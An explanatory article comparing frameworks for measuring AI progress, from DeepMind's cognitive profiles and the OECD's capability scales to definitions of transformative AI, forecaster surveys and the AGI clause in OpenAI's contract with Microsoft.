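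Fourati's second example shows how much the choice of tests matters. He applies the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model retains what it learns from one day to the next, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67%. Fourati concedes that no percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. Neither he nor Hendrycks and colleagues think a single number can fully capture general intelligence, and the ten scores in the first table remain more informative than any of the means.

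### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, published a framework with ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several of the eight at once. The framework doesn't calculate a total score.

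DeepMind's list partly overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, whereas DeepMind would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Attention, learning and metacognition are separate faculties in DeepMind's framework but not in the AGI Score.

The evaluation has three stages.

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The questions should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and some should be easy for people but hard for AI.
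2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work, even if its average score is high. They treat scoring above the median on all ten faculties as a significant pattern. This amounts to judging a system by its worst faculty, which is the strictest mean in Fourati's terms.

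The profile still involves some averaging, because each faculty covers many tasks and evaluators must combine the scores into one result. Memory, for example, includes knowledge of facts, recall of particular events and remembering to do something later. A system could do well on the first and badly on the others. Burnell and colleagues don't prescribe a method for combining scores, but they ask evaluators to report how uncertain each result is.

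Burnell and colleagues are also more lenient about workarounds. They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. A chatbot that saves notes between conversations could therefore get credit for memory that Hendrycks and colleagues might not give it. But a system that looks up a historical date online has demonstrated search rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues call such cases "thorny" and would settle them test by test.

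The comparison group is also new: a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Levels 2 to 4 of the 2023 scale compare AI with skilled adults, so the same percentile can now be much easier to reach.

Suppose ten out of 100 such adults can program. A system that writes slightly worse code than all ten still beats the other 90, so it is at the 90th percentile of the new sample but below everyone in the old comparison group of programmers. A system that beats five of the ten programmers is at the 50th percentile on the old standard, which is Competent, and at the 95th on the new one.

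The difference is smaller for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as paying attention or recognising a face. It is greatest where specialist knowledge matters, such as the legal, medical and coding knowledge that the framework includes under memory. The 2023 scale requires the 99th percentile for Exceptional AGI, and the 2026 framework has a 99th-percentile system among its example profiles, so a headline writer could easily confuse the two. Burnell and colleagues don't equate them, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

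The framework is still a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe three invented systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which DeepMind is working with academics to fill.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators are nine separate scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and Level 5 requires a system to reproduce every aspect of the relevant human ability.

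The scale for manipulation, or handling objects, shows how the levels progress. A Level 1 robot can move cereal boxes between fixed positions in a warehouse. At Level 2 it can pick up toy blocks from a table and put them in a container, at Level 3 it can lay the table for a meal, and at Level 4 it can unload a dishwasher. A Level 5 robot can help a person get dressed.

The OECD rated the state of the art as follows.

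| Scale | Rating | What Level 5 would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Learning any language from a small sample |
| Social interaction | 2 | Fitting into any social setting |
| Problem solving | 2 for symbolic systems; language models mix Levels 1 and 3 | Solving messy problems that span several fields |
| Creativity | 3 | Inventing a style that dominates the fashion market |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Judging when to delegate or abandon a long task |
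| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Doing scientific research or arguing legal cases |
| Vision | 3 | Seeing as well as a person in all conditions |
| Manipulation | 2 | Helping a person get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Assisting people with disabilities at home |

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, these ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5, and a first update was planned for the beginning of 2026. The language models used for the ratings include GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

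A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where these existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

The quality of the evidence varies by ability. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at Level 2 and only three at Level 4. They also rated 32 component abilities using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the opinions of ChatGPT. There were no comprehensive tests for creativity. The OECD puts AI at Level 3 for creativity because its output can be surprising, but also says that most generative systems "struggle to produce surprising outputs".

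Some of the examples are uneven too. In the example for Level 5, the top of the metacognition scale, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, decide how closely the name must match, and email the file to someone called Jason. That seems far easier than the trade-offs between long-running tasks in the level's description.

In both the OECD's scale and the AGI Score, the choice of categories affects how visible a weakness is. The OECD finds, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that language models don't keep learning after training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give the models zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. The OECD rates memory together with knowledge and learning, and places the models at Level 3 out of 5. Their lack of real-time learning is mentioned only in the description of that level.

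The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. This benchmark would demand much more physical ability than the definitions from DeepMind and from Hendrycks and colleagues, which don't require motor skills. It would also need to specify that a single system must reach Level 5 on every scale. The OECD rates the best that AI as a whole can do reliably on each scale, so nine specialist systems could each reach Level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general.

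### From levels to jobs

The OECD described AI in terms of human abilities mainly to compare it with what work demands of people. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* explains how experts read the description of an occupation or task in O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations, and judge what level it requires on each scale. The gap is the difference between that level and AI's current level.

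The OECD tentatively judges that a teacher needs Level 5 in language and social interaction and Level 4 in problem solving to adapt lessons to pupils' different needs and interests. On the 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short in language and three in social interaction. It was also two levels short in problem solving, if the symbolic systems' Level 2 is the right comparison.

In May 2026 the OECD extended the comparison across occupations in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which calculates an AI Capability Gap index from all nine scales. A small gap means current AI is close to having the abilities an occupation requires, so the occupation is more exposed. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend more on judgement,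 social interaction or varied physical activity had larger gaps.

Kitchen and restaurant work ranks near the top, which is a little surprising given how the OECD rated robots in 2024. The explanation may be that the gap can be small either because AI is good at what a job requires or because the OECD judges that the job requires relatively low levels of ability.

A total gap can also hide as much as the AGI Score does. If the index is a plain sum, a job one level beyond AI on three scales has the same total as a job three levels beyond AI on one. Modest improvements might be enough to automate the first job, while automating the second could require researchers to solve one hard problem. The kind of AI matters as well. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker, who may both be highly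 exposed but to entirely different technologies, and would need different retraining.

Even a perfect gap index would measure only potential impact. The OECD says that its measure doesn't predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation, how employers organise work and what people choose to allow. Its plan for studying an occupation also includes asking people in that line of work about things a capability level doesn't measure: whether society wants AI to do a task at all, whether a suitable product exists or is on its way, and what workers would have to change.

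The index describes what jobs require, which a capability scale does not. A rating of "Level 3 in language" doesn't show how AI might affect society until someone has established which jobs require Level 3. An education ministry can use that information to see where large changes are technically possible and start asking about the other factors involved. But the index covers only occupations, so it doesn't measure effects outside work, such as fraud or political persuasion. It may also underestimate the distance to full automation, because a job requires one system with all the necessary abilities, while the ratings may come from several systems.

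*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), published by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that exposure indices vary widely with the method. Older measures of computerisation and automation rated lower-paid workers in routine jobs as most exposed, while recent ones based on AI capabilities gave the highest ratings to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD's measure is also based on capabilities, but it ranks factory and kitchen work just below office work.

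## Transformative AI and other scales of social change

The OECD's gap index starts from what AI can do and works towards its possible effect on jobs. Writers on transformative AI instead start from a given scale of social change and leave open which abilities would bring it about.

### From Karnofsky to Dafoe

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority. He wanted to know how large the effects of a cause could be at the extreme, and he chose these revolutions because they were the largest changes that came to mind.

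Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

1. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
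3. It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the test about jobs and wages contains a number, and it measures capability, since AI passes if it could do the work, whether or not any employer uses it. Passing on either jobs or wages is enough. If the best-paid fifth of workers earned 60% of all wages, software that could do only their jobs would fail on jobs but pass on wages, so Karnofsky would count it as transformative. He admits that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thinks AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%.

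Most people who came across the term "transformative AI" thought it meant something milder than Open Philanthropy intended. Open Philanthropy later attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show how large a change it meant, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

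Allan Dafoe, who led a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, deliberately chose a milder definition. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". The words "could lead to" cover potential as well as realised impact. Because the definition includes power, a shift in the military balance can count even if the economy hardly changes.

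Dafoe explained in a footnote that he meant changes of intermediate size, larger than the routine reorganisation of an industry and smaller than an industrial revolution. He thought this would connect his field to the wider debate about AI and keep researchers alert to large changes that start small, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He accepted that researchers might lose sight of the biggest effects as a result. Those effects remained part of his case for studying the subject, and Dafoe (2022) wrote that AI might change welfare, wealth and power more than the nuclear or industrial revolution did.

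*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) pointed out that some people used "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change society about as much as electricity did, while others meant something far more drastic.

### Three levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone define three levels by the change an AI technology or application could cause. They keep both earlier sizes of change and add a smaller one.

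| Level | Potential change | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people operate by talking to it, automated decision-making |
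| Radically transformative AI | As above, and extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

The levels are based on three dimensions, one of which, practical irreversibility, is required at every level. A change is practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Trying to abolish electricity now would probably kill many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons changed warfare permanently for a different reason, which is that people now know how to make and use them.

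Breadth is the number of areas of life that change, and it separates the bottom level from the middle one. Electricity changed almost everything people do, whereas nuclear technology mainly affected the military and infrastructure. Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies. These start with much room for improvement, and people eventually use them widely, for many purposes and with many spillovers.

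Extremity, the size of a change relative to its period, separates the middle level from the top one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both rise sharply at the industrial revolution. They find no such turn at any other technological transformation.

Requiring irreversibility produces some odd results. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because society has shown that it can reduce such bias, so even a serious harm is excluded if people could still correct it. Yet they give the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878, as an example of a change that society can hardly undo. The bottom level sets no minimum for how extreme a change must be, so a trivial change could arguably qualify if it was practically irreversible.

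Breadth and extremity also don't fit neatly on a single scale. A change can be narrow or broad, and moderate or extreme, which makes four combinations, but the scale has only three levels. The top level requires breadth, so an extreme change confined to one sector would be at the lowest level, along with the keyboard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that breadth and extremity often go together and that, for pragmatic reasons, their scale assumes they do. They also accept that critics might place surveillance or autonomous weapons at a higher level if these led to lasting dictatorship or a war between great powers.

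### Why define levels by impact?

The main argument is that AI could transform society without matching human cognition. Karnofsky imagined a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. The system might do nothing else well. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that many separate services could together do most economically relevant tasks without any one of them being an AGI. In either case, a government watching only for AGI could miss the transformation.

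AI may reach the bottom level without improving. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the surveillance tools of their time could permanently change policing and privacy if states used them widely enough. They included the middle level partly to make discussion with skeptical experts easier. Many experts thought radical transformation was centuries away or impossible, but they might be willing to discuss something on the scale of electricity.

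AI need not pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change. A sudden technical leap might also bring radical change without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning. Officials who plan to act at the middle level are therefore assuming that AI will not skip it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the relation between the levels underexplored and recommend preparing for several scenarios.

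### Assigning a level means making a forecast

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the word "potential" in every definition because nobody can be certain in advance what change a technology will cause. Google DeepMind's scale also measures potential, but of a kind that a system can demonstrate in a laboratory. No laboratory test can show that a surveillance system will permanently alter the power of the state. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology.

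The definitions also don't specify how likely the change must be or how soon it must happen. Suppose a new system has a 5% chance of transforming the whole economy within 20 years and a 60% chance of doing so within a century. Three assessors who accept this forecast might still classify the system differently. One might call it transformative because the change is possible, and another because the change is likely in the long run. A third might decide it isn't transformative because the change is unlikely within any period a government plans for.

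Such forecasts have a poor record even among people close to the technology. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did rather well in naming scaled-up language models, before ChatGPT existed, as one plausible route to the middle level. Their other example, offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from records of past ones, has attracted far less public notice. They concede that claims about which advances lead to which level are "likely to be highly subjective and uncertain".

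Waiting for proof of a technology's impact takes too long. Open Philanthropy suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened. Seeing this in 1810 would have required a forecast, and anyone who waited a century for the evidence would have been too late to influence the outcome. In his review for LawAI, Matthijs Maas describes a version of this problem that legislators face, called the Collingridge dilemma. They have to choose their terms early, before they fully understand what a technology will do.

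Even long after a social change, the judgment that it is practically irreversible remains provisional. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that radically transformative AI might undo changes that seemed permanent, such as the inequality between nations that colonialism left behind. If it did, those changes would have been practically irreversible only with the means available at the time.

It can also be unclear what the level should apply to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has caused a radical transformation alone. Plant domestication and steam power seem to have started the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but the full change came from clusters of technologies interacting with the rest of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard AI as a method that produces such a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robot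 learning. It may therefore make sense to call AI as a whole transformative, even if no one could say how much of the transformation a particular model caused.

### Defining transformation by growth

A growth rate is easier to check than a historical comparison. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. If the economy normally grows by 3% a year, the threshold is 30%.

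At an annual growth rate of *g*, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and 2.6 years at 30%. Even optimists in the industry rarely suggest rates as high as 30%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario".

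Growth is a good measure to consider because many economic historians regard the industrial revolution as the start of self-sustaining growth, and growth statistics are available for most countries. But Cotra's assumption about profitable use means the definition still depends on a forecast. If regulation or caution kept the software out of most workplaces, measured growth would fall short of the threshold, and someone would have to estimate what it could have been.

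Measuring growth also misses some kinds of transformation. No growth threshold would have identified nuclear weapons as transformative, and AI that helped a dictator stay in power forever might barely change economic output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a broad rise in productivity as an indicator of their middle level, but they say that treating this as the only effect is an oversimplification. They also note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions, so the indicator may come late.

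### The Technological Richter Scale

In his book *On the Edge*, the forecaster Nate Silver proposed a ten-level scale for technologies of every kind, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The lowest four levels run from a half-formed thought in the shower to an invention that somebody pays for. The other six are as follows.

| Level | Importance | Silver's examples |
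|---|---|---|
| 5 | Successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, nuclear weapons |
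| 10 | Defines a new epoch for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species |

Like the earthquake scale, Silver's scale is logarithmic, with each level about ten times as powerful as the one below and proportionally rarer. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's magnitude with instruments, but Silver has no unit of social impact, so he sets the levels by comparison with familiar inventions, and people disagree about those comparisons. He puts blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at Level 7 and the microwave oven at Level 6. Mowshowitz thinks this is absurd and would put blockchain at a low 6 at best.

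A more important disagreement concerns nuclear weapons. Silver ranks them above electricity because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and he counts that possibility even though it has not happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them below electricity because their effects were concentrated in a few domains. Both scales measure social change and allow for potential, but Silver gives more weight to the worst case, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give more weight to breadth.

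Writing when GPT-4 was the standard for comparison, Mowshowitz thought that AI would reach Level 8 even without major improvements, once people had learned to use what existed. He also found it hard to imagine AI stopping at Level 9, since systems that powerful would probably help to build superintelligence and so reach Level 10. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* connects Level 10 with a combination of AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that are nearly as versatile, and advances in materials and manufacturing, which implies that even a superb AI model would not be enough by itself.

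### What forecasters expect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has twice asked its panel about Silver's scale. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel had 339 experts in 2025. About 40% worked in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Panelists estimate how likely AI's "net impact on human society" is to have reached each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040.

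In the first round, in mid-2025, experts gave AI an average 32% chance of reaching Level 9 or higher, and members of the public gave it 22%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The latest round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Level by the end of 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
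|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore gave a 35% chance of Level 9 or higher. Some people joined or left between the rounds, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times are a better measure of how opinion changed. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

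An average of about 8 suggests that experts expect something like electricity, but this is misleading if Silver's factor of ten is taken literally. Let the impact of a Level 8 technology be 1, so that Level 9 is 10 and Level 10 is 100. The experts' probabilities then give an expected impact of

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8

with almost nothing added by the lower levels. That corresponds to about Level 9.1, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of Level 10. The result is only as good as the factor of ten, but it shows why two people with similar average levels might disagree sharply about how much AI matters.

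The question can be read in different ways. "Net" impact could mean that harms cancel out benefits, so AI that did enormous good and enormous damage might score low. Someone who believes that AI will have made an industrial revolution inevitable by 2040, with most of the effects still to come, could also reasonably answer either Level 8 or Level 9. Murphy and colleagues say they will never mark the answers right or wrong, because the question is "inherently subjective". They offered prizes for well-argued reasons instead.

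The 2026 round also asked about AGI, which allows a rough comparison between capability and impact. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, or about 20% overall. The same group gave a 35% chance of Level 9 or higher by 2040. The figures mix medians with averages, but they suggest that many experts agree with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone that AI could change the course of history before it matches professionals at everything.

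Forecasts about capability can become outdated within weeks. The same round asked experts to predict the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panellist could be surprised by such a result without changing a forecast about society.

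Another question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute was trying to make a subjective judgement scoreable, since it can check the answers by polling the panel. The answers are not the probabilities of each outcome. Someone certain that progress would be moderate should still answer 25% for rapid if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the institute for reporting such answers as if they were probabilities, and argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

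Economic statistics avoid that difficulty. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about AI's economic consequences. Forecasts of growth or employment cover less than Silver's scale does, but government statisticians will eventually publish the figures needed to score them.

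## OpenAI's five stages and the AGI clause in its Microsoft contract

OpenAI and its longtime investor Microsoft made AGI a condition in a contract worth billions of dollars, so someone would eventually have had to decide whether OpenAI had built it. A vague level can do more damage there than in a survey, where nobody loses money over the answer. OpenAI has its own five-level scale of progress, but AGI is not one of the levels, and none of the published or leaked contract terms mention the scale.

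### The five stages

OpenAI presented the scale to its staff at a company meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg reproduced an internal document with one-line definitions, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated them. The last column below is an interpretation of what each definition measures.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | How people communicate with the system |
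| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Performance compared with people |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Ability to act, which is close to autonomy |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | The kind of result the system contributes to |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The role the system can fill |

Only Level 2 has a fuller definition. According to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. This definition specifies a comparison group, as Google DeepMind's scale does, but the standard is odd because a doctorate makes little difference to solving a basic problem, and the definition doesn't specify the subject of the doctorate.

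The other levels have no standard of performance. A script that deletes old files meets the Level 3 requirement of taking actions, and so does an agent that books the wrong flight. A search engine can aid in invention, which is the requirement for Level 4. Level 5 requires doing the work of an organisation, but a defence ministry's work is much harder than a village bakery's. Organisations also sign contracts and can be sued, and the Level 5 definition leaves open whether people would still be responsible for what the system did.

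Axios suspected that AI companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another". It also complained that neither OpenAI's scale nor DeepMind's covers systems that act on their own initiative. That is a little unfair to DeepMind, which grades autonomy in a separate table, but it is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's Level 3, which would include both an agent that waits for approval before every action and one that works unsupervised for a week.

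### Whether the order must hold

OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that the company's systems were at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. Giving a system a single level makes sense only if each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

There is no strong reason to expect AI to reach Level 3 (Agents) before Level 4 (Innovators). Karnofsky's imagined AI scientist would be an Innovator even if it could not do an errand such as buying a train ticket. Errands require reliability, whereas an inventor can fail many times and still succeed.

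A system could be a valuable Innovator even if it is unreliable at booking holidays. Suppose a booking takes 20 steps, and the system gets each one right 95% of the time and cannot correct mistakes. It would complete 0.95²⁰ of bookings, or about 36%. Suppose it also proposes battery materials, each with an independent 1% chance of working. If a laboratory tests 300 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

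Level 5 seems to depend on Level 3, since almost any organisation has to act reliably. But it doesn't obviously depend on Level 4, the Innovator level, because many organisations, such as payroll offices, never invent anything. OpenAI's short definitions include no rule for rating a system that skips a level, so one that could invent but not run errands might be at Level 4 or Level 2. Listing which of the five descriptions a system meets would avoid this problem.

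OpenAI's later goals also span more than one level. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would both act and invent. According to The Decoder, they would "define what that means" when the time came. In a 2026 note reported by TechRadar, OpenAI estimated that AI systems would by that date do a significant portion of its research alongside its staff. That is a weaker target, since AI could do much of a laboratory's work while people directed every project. The same note set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

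Goldman asked whether AGI was Level 4, Level 5 or some unannounced Level 6. The Decoder matched OpenAI's definition of AGI to Level 5, but a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Software that could run a small accountancy firm would do the work of an organisation without outperforming people at most jobs. A system that did outperform individual workers at most jobs might still be bad at coordinating those jobs. Goldman suspected that leaving AGI off the scale was convenient for OpenAI, because its commercial terms with Microsoft would change once it reached AGI.

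### A definition made for a charter

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, more than a year before Microsoft invested. In it, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy, performance and generality, with generality measured by how much economically valuable work the systems do better than humans.

The word "most" in the definition could refer to hours, jobs or pay, and each would give a different answer. The answer also depends on the date. Farming was most people's work in 1800, so a machine that could do all of it would have come close to meeting the definition then, but would fall far short today. If AI makes some work very cheap, people may spend their time and money on other work, and the share of valuable work that AI can do might fall even though AI has become no worse.

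OpenAI has also defined AGI in other ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans". In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever kept the charter's test of economically valuable work but replaced "highly autonomous" with "automated". When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's investment, it described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to world-expert level. A system that mastered every science but couldn't cook, nurse or build could meet the 2019 description without meeting the charter's.

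This variety is acceptable in a statement of purpose, since a charity can work towards a goal it hasn't defined exactly. A contract needs a more precise definition if one party will lose valuable rights when the other reaches the goal.

### How the clause changed

The AGI clause changed several times between 2019 and 2026. The companies published some of the terms, but the 2023 test is known only from leaks and later court evidence.

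| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No contractual test published | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence, which covered only "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI's public statements |
| 2023 | Ability to earn investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft had approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights | Press reports of undisclosed terms |
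| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declared, and an expert panel verified | Exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods | Terms published by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | None for payments | Nobody | No payments | Terms published by both companies |

### 2019: the board decides

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire. In its announcement, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies". It later made this limit explicit on its company structure web page, which Goldman quotes, stating that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that AGI falls outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

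According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would keep control of the most powerful systems no matter how much investors had paid towards them, so the AGI level was a safety measure as well as a commercial term.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration. Even without declaring AGI, OpenAI could use the possibility as leverage in negotiations. Its dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power limited how far it could push, as did the risk that Microsoft would sue.

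Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism. Emails in the court filings support the claim that Microsoft was behind. In a June 2019 message described by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far ahead Google was in training models.

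### 2023: the ability to earn $100 billion

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. The companies did not publish the agreement, but in December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

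Reports differ on how this profit test related to the older definition of AGI. The passage Willison quotes makes it a necessary condition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as an addition to the requirement that a system outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. A later article by The Decoder describes a separate category, "Sufficient AGI", added to the original clause. Requiring OpenAI to pass both tests would have made AGI harder to declare, while accepting either one would have given OpenAI a second way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

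The test required systems to have the ability to earn $100 billion in profit, not to have earned it already. Many summaries left out the word "ability" and reduced the test to "AGI means $100 billion in profit". In the terms used for impact-based scales, the test measured potential impact, and it counted only the profit that investors could collect.

The difference mattered because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It could not have met a test of profit earned for years, but a convincing forecast would be enough to meet a test of ability, so Microsoft might lose its exclusive rights before it had received its return.

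Any such forecast needs a time limit, since a product that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years but not in five. The forecast also needs assumptions about prices, running costs and competitors, none of which are properties of the AI. If a rival released an equally good model for free, OpenAI's system could lose the ability to earn $100 billion without becoming any less capable. OpenAI's board would decide whether the threshold had been met, but The Decoder reports that Microsoft had to approve the method, which gave it some control over how favourable the assumptions could be.

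The target was also due to rise. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, which came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, put Microsoft's expected return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. California Insider reports that the figure would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. If those increases compounded, four would have raised the figure to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴) before inflation. If the threshold for AGI followed the same schedule, a system that qualified one year might not have qualified the next.

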